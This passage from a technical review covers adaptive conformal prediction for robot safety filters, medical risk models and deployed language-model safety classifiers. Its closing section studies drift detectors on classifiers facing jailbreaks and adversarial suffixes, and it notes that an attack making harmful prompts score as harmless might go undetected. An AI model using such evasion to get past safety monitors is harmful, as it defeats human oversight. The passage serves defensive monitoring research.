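The cost c_t is 0 if the robot kept its distance and rises to 1 for the worst violation. The user chooses β. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and β = 10, a harmless miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, while the worst violation lowers it by 0.0545.

The average of L_t tends to α for the same reason as before. The planner allows for any error up to the threshold, so a violation can happen only on a miss. Each violation therefore adds at least 1 to the total of L_t, and each unit of cost adds at least β. So in the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average cost is at most α/β, which is 0.01 in this example.

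Wu and colleagues have to assume that an acceptable action always exists, even when the threshold is at its maximum. They suggest a backup such as emergency braking or hovering, but engineers would again have to show separately that the backup is safe.

In four simulated control problems, the cost-aware method had fewer and less costly violations than standard adaptive conformal inference at the same α. On MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the results for three of the settings were:

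| Method | α | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

Most of the improvement at α = 0.1 came from fewer violations, since the average cost per violation fell only from 0.063 to 0.052. The standard method with α = 0.01 did better on all three measures than the cost-aware method with α = 0.1, so on this problem the engineers could have gained more by lowering α than by weighting failures by their cost. The cost-aware method's clearer advantage is its proven limit on average cost.

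### Why a cautious planner may still want sets

Prediction sets may still be useful when losses can be limited directly. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue that sets are the right information for one kind of risk-averse user, who wants a result that is good enough with high probability. A user who wants the best average result should act on calibrated probabilities instead.

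For each situation X, this user chooses an action a(X) and states a guaranteed utility ν(X), where utility measures how good the result is. The requirement is

P(utility of a(X) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

and the user wants ν(X) to be as high as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove two results about this problem.

If the user knows only that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5, the best rule is to take the action with the best worst-case outcome in the set. No other rule based on the sets has a better guarantee under the least favourable distribution of the data.

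The other result is that prediction sets keep all the information this user needs. With full knowledge of the distribution, one could compute the best possible actions and guaranteed utilities. For each situation, the prediction set can then be the outcomes for which the chosen action achieves at least the guaranteed utility. By the requirement above, these sets contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Choosing the action with the best worst case in each set guarantees at least as much utility as the original action.

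The best sets therefore depend on the decision, and a single threshold on a score such as the absolute error may not produce them. Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Risk Averse Calibration, that builds such sets from any model's estimated probabilities. Its coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, so it does not apply to a robot on a street where conditions change.

This definition of risk aversion can also lead to dangerous decisions. Suppose somebody is near the robot on half of all steps and, on each of those, steps into its path with probability 20%. Driving on is worth 1 if nothing happens and −1,000 in a collision, and braking is worth 0. If the robot always drives on, its utility is 1 with probability

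0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%

At α = 0.1 this is the best policy by the definition above, because it guarantees a utility of 1 in every situation. The corresponding sets include every outcome when nobody is near and leave out the collision when someone is. Changing a collision's utility from −1,000 to −1,000,000 would not change the best policy, because the requirement does not depend on how bad the worst 10% of results are.

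Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to coverage within chosen groups. If the engineers require 90% coverage on the steps when somebody is nearby, the robot has to include the collision in the set and brake. The argument for prediction sets is therefore strongest when the user has considered the worst outcomes in choosing α and the groups.

### Adaptive sets compared with fixed thresholds

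Defenders of adaptive sets can accept these objections and still recommend the method, because a robot needs some safety margin and the usual alternative is a fixed one. In the test with recorded pedestrians, adapting the working level increased the closest approach from 8 cm to about 80 cm, although both versions collided with someone.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. They study safety filters, which let a robot pursue its task until an action looks dangerous and then switch to a backup policy. A learned model predicts a safety value for each action, and an ordinary filter switches when the value falls below a fixed threshold. Their method, ACoFi, raises the threshold when the model has recently overestimated safety.

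The score is how far the predicted safety value exceeded the value the filter calculated after the next observation. For example, if the filter predicted 5.0 and then calculated 4.2, the score is 0.8. Adaptive conformal inference sets a margin for these scores, and the filter uses the backup whenever the prediction minus the margin is too low.

Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that steered around two obstacles, first under its training conditions and then with random disturbances. A second test, CarGoal, had more obstacles and more complicated dynamics. The table gives averages per run, with α = 0.2 for the first four rows and α = 0.4 for CarGoal. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is too low.

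| Test | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Car, speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Car, steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Car, both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
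| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 44.0 | 435.0 | 415.8 |

In the first four rows, ACoFi used the backup more often, so a higher fixed threshold might have had a similar effect. CarGoal is better evidence for ACoFi, which had less than a third as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold while using the backup slightly less. The robot reached 1.32 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 without a filter, so both filters cut the number of goals by more than three quarters. At α = 0.1, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps to 19.9, but goals also fell to 0.80.

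Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. In the long run, for at least a fraction 1 − α of steps, the safety value after the step is at least as high as the filter's lower bound. This limits errors in a learned safety value, not collisions. The filter calculates both the prediction and the later value with learned functions, so it can't detect an error that both share. If the model mistakes a glass door for open space before and after the step, the error score is zero. The guarantee also doesn't cover the backup policy, which is only the safest one found with the model.

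Zhou and colleagues compared planners with and without adaptive margins in 100 simulated runs for each type of random disturbance. Without a margin, a wheeled robot never reached its goal safely and a quadrotor drone did so in 40% to 45% of runs. With adaptive margins, both succeeded in every run. The comparison shows that some margin was necessary, but it did not test a fixed one. Zero collisions in 100 runs shows only that the collision rate is below about 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

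### Medical predictions and language models

Fixed thresholds can fail badly when a model is used in a new setting. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. Prediction sets with a 90% target covered 97% of cases in the original data, but only 22% to 25% of patients in MIMIC, a database of hospital records. For two of the models, nearly all the sets for MIMIC patients contained a single answer, which made them look precise, but about three quarters of them were wrong.

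This study tested the models on stored records instead of monitoring patients over time. If a hospital had used adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 and learned each diagnosis before the next prediction, the limit of 21 excess misses would have forced the sets to widen within about 30 patients. But a wider set for a yes-or-no diagnosis contains both answers, so it doesn't indicate which one is correct.

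*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows a similar effect in a system that uses a language model to answer questions with ten options. When the data changed, the miss rate of a fixed threshold roughly quadrupled, while that of online conformal prediction stayed close to its 10% target. However, the online sets contained between 8.5 and 8.9 of the ten options on average. An operator who watched only coverage would have seen little sign of a problem. The hospital or the robot's engineers should therefore also monitor set size and the underlying model's errors.

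When a classifier screens prompts to a language model, labels usually arrive too late to measure coverage or update a threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) therefore monitors the classifier's scores, which are available without labels. The detector compares the last 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much.

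Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts, jailbreaks and prompts with adversarial suffixes. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of the tests, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

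An alarm in this test does not mean that the classifier became less accurate. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not, so the scores would have changed even if every classification had been correct. Conversely, an attack that makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones might leave the score distribution unchanged.

False alarms are also a practical problem, occurring on 2.0% to 9.5% of streams without a change, depending on the classifier. If that rate held for every 500 prompts, a service with a million prompts a day would have 40 to 190 false alarms daily. With more varied traffic, the rate was 5.4 times higher until Leong recalibrated the detector. A detector based on betting reduced false alarms to at most 1% of streams, but it missed 23% to 43% of the changes for the two larger classifiers. Leong also tried to restore coverage after an alarm by reweighting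 the old calibration cases, but reports that this often failed.
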